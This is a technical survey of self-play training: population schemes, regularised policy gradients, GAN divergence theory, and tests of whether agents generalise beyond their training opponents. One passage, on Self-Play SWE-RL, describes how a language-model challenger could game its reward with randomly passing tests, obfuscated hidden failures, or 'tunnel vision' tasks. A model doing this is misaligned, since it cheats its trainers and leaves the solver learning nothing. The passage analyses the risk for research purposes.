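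Each individual agent fits the second reading, that it plays to beat the opponents it met in training. The agents in rounds 17 to 25 always play paper because rock was the most common move among their predecessors when the run began. We could predict their moves, and their losses to scissors, from the opponent pool alone. The mixture has low exploitability, but it doesn't adapt to its opponent either, since an agent is drawn at random before the game starts.

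In other games, a single member may be worth more. If the game has a large transitive part, later agents are also more skilled. In a game with many moves, an opponent's early moves may reveal which past agent it is. A best response to the mixture could then adapt its play to that opponent, and would look much more like an agent trying to win, at least against familiar opponents.

Designers can also train a single network to play the mixture. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains one network to find best responses and a second, the one to deploy, to imitate their average.

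### Equilibrium mixtures of a growing population

Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, weights past agents by how useful they are instead of equally. It repeats three steps:

1. Play all the agents in the population against one another and record the results in a table.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each side picks an agent from this table.
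3. Find a best response to that equilibrium mixture and add it to the population.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more general version that can use reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response in step 3.

In rock-paper-scissors, if double oracle starts with an agent that plays only rock, it adds one that plays paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so it adds scissors next. With all three moves in the population, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and no new agent can beat that. Double oracle finishes with three agents, while fictitious play still only approximates this equilibrium after thousands of rounds. The exploitability of double oracle's mixture is 1 with one agent, 1 with two, and 0 with three, so stopping at two would have been no improvement on the starting population.

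In larger games, each new agent requires a full run of reinforcement learning, and double oracle may need a great many agents.

Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that training stops once the population can form an equilibrium mixture, because no new agent beats that mixture, even if the agents could still learn to take better advantage of bad play. For example, three agents in the disc game, evenly spaced around the centre at a distance of 0.1, tie with everyone when mixed equally. But against an opponent on the rim that always plays the "rock" position, the trio's "paper" agent wins by only 0.09, while a "paper" agent on the rim would win by 0.87.

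### Training on the rivals an agent already beats

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed rectified Nash response to keep such a population growing. Each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains only against the members that it beats or ties, so rock practises against scissors and ignores paper. They proved that the resulting objective is a measure they call effective diversity:

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\max\big(\phi(w_i, w_j),\, 0\big)$$

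where $p_i$ is the weight of agent $w_i$ in the equilibrium. The measure is large when the best agents beat one another by wide margins. For three evenly spaced agents at distance $r$ from the centre of the disc, it equals about $0.29r^2$, so training pushes the agents outwards.

Moving agents from a distance of 0.1 to the rim raises effective diversity a hundredfold. An agent at distance $r$ can lose by as much as $r$, so the same move makes each agent ten times as exploitable and therefore a worse choice to deploy alone.

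Balduzzi and colleagues also considered training each agent against the rivals that beat it. In the disc game, this moves the agents towards the centre and makes them more alike. The researchers count this as a failure because it shrinks the range of strategies. But it is the right direction for someone who plans to deploy one agent, because the agent at the centre ties with everyone.

The researchers compared the methods on Blotto and on a smoother game of the same kind. They compared two populations by letting each choose its best mixture of agents and recording the result. Rectified Nash did best, the equilibrium and uniform schemes performed about equally, and self-play did worst. At least part of self-play's poor result came from including only its final agent. When the researchers included all the agents self-play had produced, its disadvantage shrank in the smoother game, and in Blotto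 it slightly outperformed the equilibrium and uniform schemes.

Rectified Nash can also fail by producing many narrow tricks, each of which works against only one rival. The population then keeps growing without any agent in it becoming good at the game in general.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's training league for StarCraft II has three kinds of agent. Main agents train against themselves and against past and present members of the league. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. Frozen copies of all three stay in the league as opponents.

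The league uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which matches an agent more often with difficult opponents. For example, an opponent's sampling weight can be the square of the agent's chance of losing to it. If an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays 71% of its games against the hardest opponent and about 1% against the easiest. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, includes this rule among its baselines.

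Using a higher exponent on the chance of losing concentrates the games further. In the limit, the agent meets only its hardest opponent, so training improves its worst result against the league. This resembles reducing exploitability, but it covers only opponents already in the league, and the exploiters are there to find more. Robinson's proof assumes equal weights, so it doesn't guarantee that this process reaches an equilibrium.

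The designers trained each exploiter to beat particular rivals, so the second reading should fit it well, and its wins are weak evidence of how it would do against anyone else. A main agent faces far more varied opponents, so a narrow policy is less likely to survive. Even so, DeepMind described the final AlphaStar from its 2019 report as a mixture of the agents in the league's Nash equilibrium.

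### Regularised policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust a network's action probabilities in small steps to increase expected reward. This can cause cycles, which regularisation damps by adding a penalty.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, the new policy is the one that maximises

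$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[q_t(a)\big] - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

Here $q_t(a)$ is the expected result of action $a$ against the current opponent, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" $\rho$, which is usually uniformly random play. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, $\pi_t$, and a small $\eta$ makes each update small.

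The $xy$ game shows how the magnet helps. Without one, steps of size 0.1 carried the players away from the equilibrium, and after 100 steps they were 64% further out. Put the magnet at the equilibrium and set $\alpha = 0.1$. The corresponding update makes the same move as before and then divides both coordinates by $1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.01$. The squared distance now changes at each step by a factor of

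$$\frac{1.01}{1.01^2} \approx 0.990$$

After 100 steps, the players are 39% closer to the equilibrium than when they started.

The designer usually doesn't know where the equilibrium is, so the magnet pulls the players slightly away from it. Sokota and colleagues proved that in one-move games their method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player balances winning against staying close to random. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that this leaves the players somewhat exploitable. They use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every result involving paper counts double. Its Nash equilibrium is 40% rock, 20% paper and 40% scissors. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha = 0.1$, the players would settle at about 38.5%, 20% and 41.5%, and an opponent who always played scissors would win about 0.02 per game. Another method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), periodically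 moves the magnet to the current policy and does converge to a Nash equilibrium.

With these methods, the current network itself approaches the solution, so the designer can deploy it without keeping a population. But training has rewarded the network for being somewhat random as well as for winning, so anyone who infers an agent's goal from its training objective would have to conclude that this agent wants both.

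### Testing the schemes against each other

For years, researchers mostly treated ordinary policy gradients as weak baselines in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues tested this view on Liar's Dice and on four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared seven algorithms:

- three general policy gradient methods: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent
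- NFSP, which is based on fictitious play
- PSRO, which is based on double oracle
- ESCHER, which is based on counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way to solve poker-like games by tracking how much better each action would have done
- R-NaD.

They tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, with three runs per setting. They then gave the five best settings ten fresh runs each, so that a lucky run in the first round couldn't decide the result. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each and computed the exploitability of the final agents exactly.

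The three policy gradient methods did best and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was rarely competitive, and ESCHER never was. In one version of Hex, at least half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

Rudolph and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier work dismissed policy gradients. Researchers knew from theory that the unregularised versions cycle, so they expected them to fail and may not have tuned them carefully. Many studies relied on head-to-head results, which are hard to interpret in games with cycles. Default settings also gave too little regularisation. Policy gradient software usually includes a bonus for entropy, or randomness, which acts much like a uniform magnet. The best results came with a bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries ranged from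 0 to 0.01.

The experiment doesn't show that fictitious play or double oracle is bad in general. Four of the five games are similar, the researchers tested only one version of each approach, and some of the algorithms might have caught up with longer training. The winning algorithms didn't reach equilibrium either. In the version of Hex where PSRO did badly, magnetic mirror descent still had an exploitability of about 0.2 by an approximate measure.

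Later results are similar. In a small takeover-auction game, *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) reports an exploitability of 0.0007 for PPG, while NFSP's exploitability fell only from 1.83 to 1.16 in 300,000 games. A simpler policy gradient method stalled near 0.37, so the choice of method still matters. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newer policy gradient method cut exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of the earlier ones.

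### When one model sets the tasks

All these schemes assume that both sides are playing the same zero-sum game. Developers of language models also use self-play with unequal roles, where a challenger model sets problems and a solver model tries to solve them. Here, learning can stop if a model becomes very good at the game.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one language model in both roles. As challenger, it puts a bug into a real software project and supplies tests that detect the bug. As solver, it tries to fix the bug, usually eight times. The solver gets +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeed, the challenger's reward for a valid bug is

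$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The idea is to reward bugs that are hard but not impossible. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward over eight attempts works out to

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$$

The last term lowers the reward to account for the chance that all eight attempts fail. The challenger's reward is highest at $p \approx 0.26$, when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. The challenger can earn this reward even if the solver learns nothing.

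Wei and colleagues describe how a capable challenger could take advantage of this. It could write a test that passes at random with the ideal probability, whatever the solver does. If the rules forbid random tests, it could compute the result from the text of the solver's code, which is just as unpredictable in practice. If the rules also fix the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver can't find the failure. The solver then has nothing to learn from its successes or failures.

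The other strategy, called tunnel vision, needs no trickery. The challenger picks one kind of problem and adjusts its difficulty. For example, it might require the solver to complete every task in a chain. If the solver completes each task 70% of the time, its success rate on a chain of four is $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$. If the solver improves to 90%, the challenger can extend the chain to thirteen, since $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$. The challenger keeps earning close to its maximum reward without setting a different kind of task. The solver might become extremely reliable at this one kind and learn little else, and this would not be visible in its steady success rate during training.

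In chess, by contrast, taking full advantage of the rules is playing well. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far the challenger optimises its reward. They suggest basing its tasks on varied real code and keeping its behaviour close to its original instructions.

Wei and colleagues' training run didn't break down in these ways. The model's scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems, and it stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written problem descriptions. However, a challenger rewarded only for producing valid bugs did almost as well as one rewarded for how difficult the bugs were. The researchers think the success rate over a few attempts was too noisy a signal to learn much from. If so, the challenger had barely begun to optimise the part of its reward that favours these strategies, and the run is weak evidence about what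 a more capable challenger would do.

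## Does the generator in a generative adversarial network minimise any divergence?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, usually to produce realistic images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, receives an image that may be real or generated and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pushes the discriminator towards correct answers and the generator towards images that the discriminator scores as real.

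As in self-play, each network's objective changes whenever the other one learns. But a GAN can also be judged without reference to the opponent, by whether the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. A divergence measures how far two distributions differ, and is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. If every training step reduced the same divergence, training would move the generator towards a fixed goal even though its opponent kept changing. Researchers disagree about whether this happens.

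### The case of a perfect discriminator

Let $p(x)$ be the share of real images that are $x$, let $q(x)$ be the share of generated ones, and let $D(x)$ be the discriminator's output. In the original version of the game, the discriminator tries to raise the following quantity and the generator tries to lower it:

$$V = \sum_x \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,\big]$$

For a given generator, the discriminator can maximise each term of the sum separately. The slope with respect to $D(x)$ is $p(x)/D(x) - q(x)/(1 - D(x))$, which is zero at

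$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

If an image is three times as common among the generated images as among the real ones, a perfect discriminator gives it a 0.25 probability of being real.

Now put $D^*$ back into $V$. Writing $m = (p + q)/2$ for the even mixture of the two distributions gives $D^* = p/2m$ and $1 - D^* = q/2m$, so

$$V = \sum_x p\log\frac{p}{m} + \sum_x q\log\frac{q}{m} - 2\log 2 = 2\,\text{JS}(p, q) - \log 4$$

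The two sums are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, written $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$ and $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$, and their average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for distributions that don't overlap. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.)

So against a perfect discriminator, a lower $V$ means a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and the updates are small enough. In their experiments, they updated the discriminator only once per generator update, because training it to its optimum each time would take too much computation.

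### What the generator's own step does

The formula for JS holds only if the discriminator adjusts whenever $q$ changes. But the discriminator stays fixed during the generator's step, so the values $\log(1 - D(x))$ are constants, and the generator's loss is their average weighted by $q(x)$. This loss is linear in $q$, so the generator does best by putting all its probability on whatever the discriminator scores highest. Barnett (2018) proves this in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* and connects it to mode collapse, a common failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

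A coin is enough to show the effect. Suppose the real data are half heads and half tails, and the generator produces 80% heads. The perfect discriminator outputs $0.5/1.3 \approx 0.38$ for heads and $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$ for tails. Now keep this discriminator fixed and let the generator produce more tails:

| Generator's share of tails | $V$ with the discriminator fixed | Divergence implied by $V$ | True divergence |
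|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | −1.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30% | −1.36 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50% | −1.52 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.75 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| 100% | −1.90 | −0.26 | 0.22 |

The third column is $(V + \log 4)/2$, which equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence only when the discriminator is optimal. Its values go below zero, which is impossible for a divergence.

The second column falls in a straight line, tangent to the curve $2\,\text{JS} - \log 4$ at the starting point, so a small step lowers the true divergence. But the generator's loss has no minimum at 50%. The full best response, 100% tails, raises the divergence from 0.05 to 0.22 nats. A new perfect discriminator would then give heads a probability of 1 of being real and tails a probability of a third, so the next best response would be 100% heads. The generator could alternate between all heads and all tails forever, with the divergence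 staying at 0.22 nats.

Neural networks are trained in small steps, but the discriminator is never perfect. Small steps can also circle an equilibrium, as in the $xy$ game. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that simultaneous gradient steps fail to converge locally even in a very simple GAN.

### Learning where the divergence gives no direction

Most GANs use a different loss for the generator. Early in training, the discriminator may give generated images a probability of only 0.01 of being real. At that point, $\log(1 - D)$ is nearly flat as a function of the discriminator's log-odds, with a slope of size 0.01, whereas $-\log D$ has a slope of size 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended minimising $-\log D$, which is called the non-saturating loss. This loss is also linear in $q$ and has the same best response, but the derivation of the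 Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't apply to it.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, tested this loss on a problem that Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed as a thought experiment. The real data lie along a line in a high-dimensional space, and the generator's points start on a parallel line. The two distributions don't overlap, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ however far apart the lines are, and it gives no indication of which way the generator should move its points. The GAN still learned to move them onto the real data's line.

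The generator probably succeeded because the discriminator was a small network whose output changed gradually across the space between the lines. That slope could lead the generator towards the data even though the divergence was flat. But the fit could get worse as the number of dimensions grew, and giving the discriminator 100 updates per generator step worked less well than giving it 1, 5 or 10. If training worked by following a divergence, a better-trained discriminator should have helped.

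Fedus and colleagues also tested a penalty that discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply. Its designers had justified it for Wasserstein GANs, which are designed to minimise the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The penalty also helped non-saturating GANs, which are not designed to minimise that distance, on both artificial data and real images. Steadier training may therefore explain some of the benefit that researchers had credited to a better measure of distance.

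### Do true divergences work better?

The generator's usual losses push the discriminator's output for generated images towards "real", even though a perfect discriminator facing a perfect generator would output one half. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) argues in *GANs beyond divergence minimization* that these losses are therefore not divergences. In practice, the discriminator's objective also swung between large values after the discriminator's updates and very small or negative values after the generator's, much like the implied divergence in the coin example.

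Jolicoeur-Martineau then designed losses that would be true divergences if the discriminator were optimal, and compared them with others on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The score is the Fréchet Inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. These are the results with the original type of discriminator:

| Generator's loss | Score |
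|---|---|
| Original, $\log(1 - D)$ | 90 |
| Non-saturating, $-\log D$ | 58 |
| 20 new losses that are divergences | 59–66, apart from one failure at 406 |
| 10 new losses that are not | 56–67 |

In the photograph experiment, whether the loss was a divergence made no visible difference. On a simpler spiral-shaped dataset, some of the true divergences did much worse than the usual losses, although Jolicoeur-Martineau had expected them to do best. The photograph experiment used one short run per loss, so differences of a few points mean little, but its results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that GANs work because the generator's loss is a divergence.

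### Freezing the discriminator

The coin example predicts that a generator will get worse if it keeps training against a discriminator that has stopped learning. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) tested this in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* with three standard kinds of GAN, each trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of celebrities. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000.

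In all six experiments, this extra training quickly lowered the generator's loss and completely destroyed the quality of the images. It could not have lowered the loss at a Nash equilibrium, so the networks had been producing good images without having reached one.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also proved that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, the real data follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 and the generator's limit is 1, the closest generator is centred on the data with a standard deviation of 1. It produces too few extreme values, so the perfect discriminator outputs 0.33 at the centre and 0.94 three units away. The generator can then lower its loss by shifting all its output to one side, even though this makes the match worse. If the discriminator were retrained on the shifted output, the generator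 could lower its loss by moving back.

An equilibrium exists when the generator can match the data exactly, and sometimes when it can't. But common ways of stabilising GANs restrict the generator, so an exact match may be impossible.

A second version of the freezing experiment let the discriminator adjust a little from its frozen state before each generator update, and used the adjusted discriminator to compute the generator's loss. This time the loss and the images changed little. The generator's loss alone had not been enough to keep it in a good state without a discriminator that could respond.

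### The defence of the divergence view

Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, reply that some of these arguments rule out only the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They proved that with a perfect discriminator, the slope of the non-saturating loss matches the slope of another divergence, which they call the softened reverse KL. Up to a constant factor, it is

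$$\text{KL}\big(\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q \,\big\|\, p\big)$$

The connection is again a line touching a curve. In the coin example at the start, making the generator produce slightly more tails lowers the average of $-\log D$ over its output at a rate of 0.62 per unit of probability, and twice the divergence above falls at exactly the same rate.

The softened reverse KL may also explain why GANs often produce sharp images with little variety. If the data are half heads and half tails and the generator produces 99.9% heads, this divergence is 0.13. If the data are 99.9% heads and the generator produces half of each, it is 1.17. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both cases. The softened reverse KL therefore penalises a generator much more for producing things that hardly ever occur in the data than for leaving out half of what does occur. The pattern isn't universal, since Shannon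 and colleagues found little sign of it in the discriminator scores of StyleGAN, a well-known image generator.

One test of the theory used data drawn from a mixture of two bell curves and a generator that could produce only one. Since no exact match was possible, different divergences had different minima. The original loss and the non-saturating loss led to different generators, each close to the minimum of the divergence that the theory assigns to its loss. This is good evidence that the theory holds when the discriminator's task is easy and it gets several updates per generator step, as in this test.

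The reply answers another of Fedus and colleagues' examples, in which two bell curves are far apart but overlap slightly. The softened reverse KL still has a slope there, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost flat. But the reply doesn't explain the parallel lines example. The theory assumes that both distributions give every point some probability. When the generator produces points that never occur in the data, the softened reverse KL is infinite, so it gives the generator no direction either. Shannon and colleagues recommend adding noise to the generator's output, which would make the distributions overlap.

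Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, defend the original loss. They describe an ideal process in which generated points move continuously, each in the direction that reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence fastest. They prove that the divergence never rises along this path and that the generated distribution converges to the real one, given some conditions on both distributions. They also show that the original GAN algorithm simulates this process. On this view, the two networks cooperate, because the discriminator determines the direction in which the generator moves the points.

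The simulation is exact only if the discriminator is perfect, the steps are very small, and the generator can move its points where the process sends them. Huang and Zhang explain how the last condition can fail. The algorithm in effect gives each generated point its own target. If the generator moves the points only partway, they may form a distribution off the ideal path, and repeating the step may not bring it back. Jolicoeur-Martineau's partial reconciliation has a similar weakness. One could think of the generator as overshooting and the discriminator as then correcting the divergence estimate, but the correction is never complete.

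Recent textbooks and surveys mostly use the divergence to describe the ideal game. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) limits the Jensen–Shannon result to an optimal discriminator, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real training uses finite data, finite networks and alternating steps. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) links the instability of GANs to the failure of the theory's assumptions, including the assumption that the generator improves steadily. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes the discriminator as a device for finding the current generator's weaknesses. But researchers still use distances to design new losses. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025), for instance, gives the weaker Wasserstein distance as the usual intuition for why Wasserstein GANs train more stably.

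The generator approximately minimises a divergence when the discriminator is nearly optimal, the steps are small and the distributions overlap. The loss determines which divergence. Outside those conditions, nobody has found a divergence that GAN training reliably reduces at every step, but GANs can still learn.

### What carries over to agents

A good result is therefore not evidence that a fixed quantity guided each step of training. Self-play could likewise produce a strong agent through a series of objectives that each made sense only against the current opponent. Such an objective may help only temporarily. Each of Farnia and Ozdaglar's generators improved by learning to beat its current discriminator, but training it any further against the same discriminator ruined it.

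A generator is only partly comparable to a game-playing agent. It produces an image without observing the discriminator, so it can't adapt to an unfamiliar one as an agent might adapt to a new opponent.

Imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's behaviour, is a closer parallel. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that the output of a discriminator comparing the agent with the expert acts as a learned reward. If the agent eventually copies the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs one half for everything. The agent then gets the same reward whatever it does, so we can't infer what it learned to do from the final reward.

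## Do agents learn to win, or to beat the opponents they met?

Unlike a GAN's generator, a game-playing agent could change its play when its opponent changes. To find out whether agents do this, researchers test them against opponents they didn't face in training. They have done this with agents in simple video games, simulated wrestlers, small computer programs, chess engines and language models.

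The comparison is most useful when the new opponents are about as strong as the old ones and differ mainly in how they play. Otherwise, an agent may lose because it lacks skill, whatever its goal.

### Partners from another training run

Repeating a training run is a cheap way to get such opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents together, then repeated the whole run several times with a different random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events in a run. Then they let the first agent from each run play with the second agent from every run. If $\bar D$ is the average score of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ is the average for agents from different runs, the loss is

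$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

They called the effect joint-policy correlation. The agents moved around a grid and saw only the area near them. In laser tag, an agent earned a point each time it hit the other one twice with a beam of light, and the target then reappeared elsewhere. In the gathering game, the agents collected apples. In the pathfinding game, both got a point when both had reached their destinations. These are the two agents' points added together:

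| Game | Trained together | From different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% |

On the largest laser-tag map, agents lost nearly three quarters of their score when paired with a partner from another run of the same training program.

The combined score measures total tagging, not who won. Two agents that trained together might both learn to head for the same corridor after every tag, so that both score quickly. With a stranger, one of them might wait in an empty corridor. The loss is therefore partly a failure of coordination, which would explain why it hardly appears in the gathering game, where the agents can ignore each other. In a strictly zero-sum game, the two scores would always cancel out, so the combined score couldn't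 measure any loss.

Still, an agent that searched for whichever other agent was on the map should have coped better with unfamiliar ones. The results could mean that each agent had learned a reply to one particular partner, or that it had learned habits that happened to suit that partner's habits.

More varied training removed most of the loss. Lanctot and colleagues used a simplified version of PSRO to train agents against mixtures of other agents at up to ten levels of sophistication, and the loss fell to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest. On the largest map, this training lowered the agents' scores with their own partners by 1.4 points and raised their scores with strangers by 10.2 points.

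### Wrestlers that countered one opponent

The same problem appeared that year in direct contests. At the AI company OpenAI, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to play physical games (*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, 2017). In one game, sumo, each wrestler tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring. Some wrestlers were shaped like humans and others, called ants, had four legs.

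After very long training, the agents did well against some kinds of opponent but not others, such as agents trained with a different seed. Their win rates also rose and fell during training as each side adjusted to the other. OpenAI's project summary, *Competitive Self Play*, describes the policies as "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents".

Bansal and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents from an agent's own past. They trained sumo wrestlers under each scheme and matched them against one another. These are the average win rates, with draws making up part of the rest:

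| Opponents during training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version of the opponent gave the lowest win rate for both bodies, but the best scheme depended on the body. The researchers suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so playing against it wastes time, whereas an untrained ant can be a decent opponent in a small ring.

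They also trained three wrestlers in one pool, each facing the others and their past versions, and compared the best one with the best of three wrestlers trained alone. The pool produced clearly better humanoids but made little difference for ants. They suspect that separate ant runs led to similar behaviour, so the pool added little variety.

Some of what the wrestlers learned was useful without any opponent. The researchers put a sumo humanoid in a simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training, and set the inputs that normally describe the opponent to zero. In the weakest wind it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. So an agent's balance can be general even if its tactics are not. This makes it a little more likely that a wrestler that loses to an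 unfamiliar opponent is using the wrong tactics rather than controlling its body poorly.

Training against a varied pool of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, has since become common, so these 2017 results mainly show what happens without such a pool. They support the view that agents trained for a long time against a single partner learn to beat that partner rather than to win in general.

### Programs that fight in a computer's memory

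Core War, a programming game from 1984, allows a cleaner test because players have written programs for it for decades. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. They can overwrite any cell, including each other's code. A warrior loses a process, or running thread, when that process executes an instruction that ends it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, some copy themselves, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

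Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve warriors. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The method works as follows:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Have the language model write new warriors and alter existing ones.
3. Run each candidate in the same memory as the champions of earlier rounds, and score it.
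4. Sort the candidates by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keep the best of each type.
5. When the round ends, add its best warrior to the champions and start the next round.

A fight between $N$ warriors is worth $N$ points, spread evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment share the points equally. If one warrior in a duel dies halfway through, each gets 0.5 points for the first half, and the survivor gets 1 more for the second. The score therefore rewards both staying alive and eliminating others.

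The researchers first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Almost all the human warriors (96.3%) lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but each evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. Most had found a way to beat their one opponent that did not work on most others, as the second reading predicts.

Then the researchers ran the method for many rounds, starting from each of 96 human-written warriors, and tested the champions in duels against 317 human-written warriors. Apart from the starting warrior, all the training opponents were evolved programs. On average, the share of human-written warriors that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds. One of the better champions, which the researchers chose as an example, beat 80% of them and beat or tied 85%.

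The share rose even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. This is surprising, because in the disc game that kind of training cycles. One explanation is that Core War has a large transitive part, so some improvements help against nearly every opponent. Another is that every round's search began with all the earlier champions as candidates, so good code could survive after the opponents it was useful against were gone. Extra rounds also added more search, which could have improved the warriors even if their opponents had stayed the same.

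Training each warrior against up to ten earlier champions instead of one reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77%.

The champions from the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which the researchers measured by their scores against each human warrior, but not in code. They compare this to different species evolving eyes independently. The convergence was weak, however. It appeared in averages over many runs but not in every run, and if the trend continued, full convergence would take exponentially many rounds. Part of it may also reflect greater strength, since any two warriors that beat everyone would have similar scores.

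These results count against the second reading for the later champions. An observer who knew which evolved programs a champion had trained against would not expect it to do so well against human-written ones. But the results give much weaker support to the first reading, that the agent pursues winning in general. A warrior is at most 100 instructions long and doesn't learn during or between fights. The best-scoring types start a great many processes, and they do well because an enemy has to stop every one. This rule of thumb works against almost any opponent, and a warrior can follow it without detecting the opponent at all.

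### Chess with a piece missing

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project whose chess program, Leela, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Strong engines have beaten humans in normal chess for about twenty years, so the project now lets people play Leela with a handicap, called odds. At knight odds, for example, Leela starts without one of its knights. The rules and the aim of the game stay the same, but unlike in self-play, the opponent is much weaker than Leela, and the positions rarely or never occurred in training.

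The first change matters because Leela plays an equal in self-play, so its network learns to estimate the result against an equal. Suppose Leela is a knight down and can either exchange queens or keep them on the board. Against an equal, it will almost certainly lose either way, but it might estimate its chances as 2% with the exchange and 1.9% without, so it would exchange queens. Against a human, keeping the queens might give it a 60% chance and exchanging them only 40%, because a simpler position is easier for the human to win.

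The project's first remedy was a setting called Contempt, which adjusts the program's search for how much stronger Leela is than its opponent and leaves the network unchanged. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* describes settings that assumed a rating of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 95% in a normal game. The project estimated that, with this correction, the program would perform at about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, at knight odds with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move.

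The second change is harder to correct with a setting. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that ordinary networks, even with Contempt, quickly got worse as the handicap grew. They did especially badly without bishops, because the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and the program neglected pawn weaknesses that the bishops would normally have covered. Contempt had already corrected for the weaker opponent, so the unfamiliar positions probably caused much of the remaining trouble.

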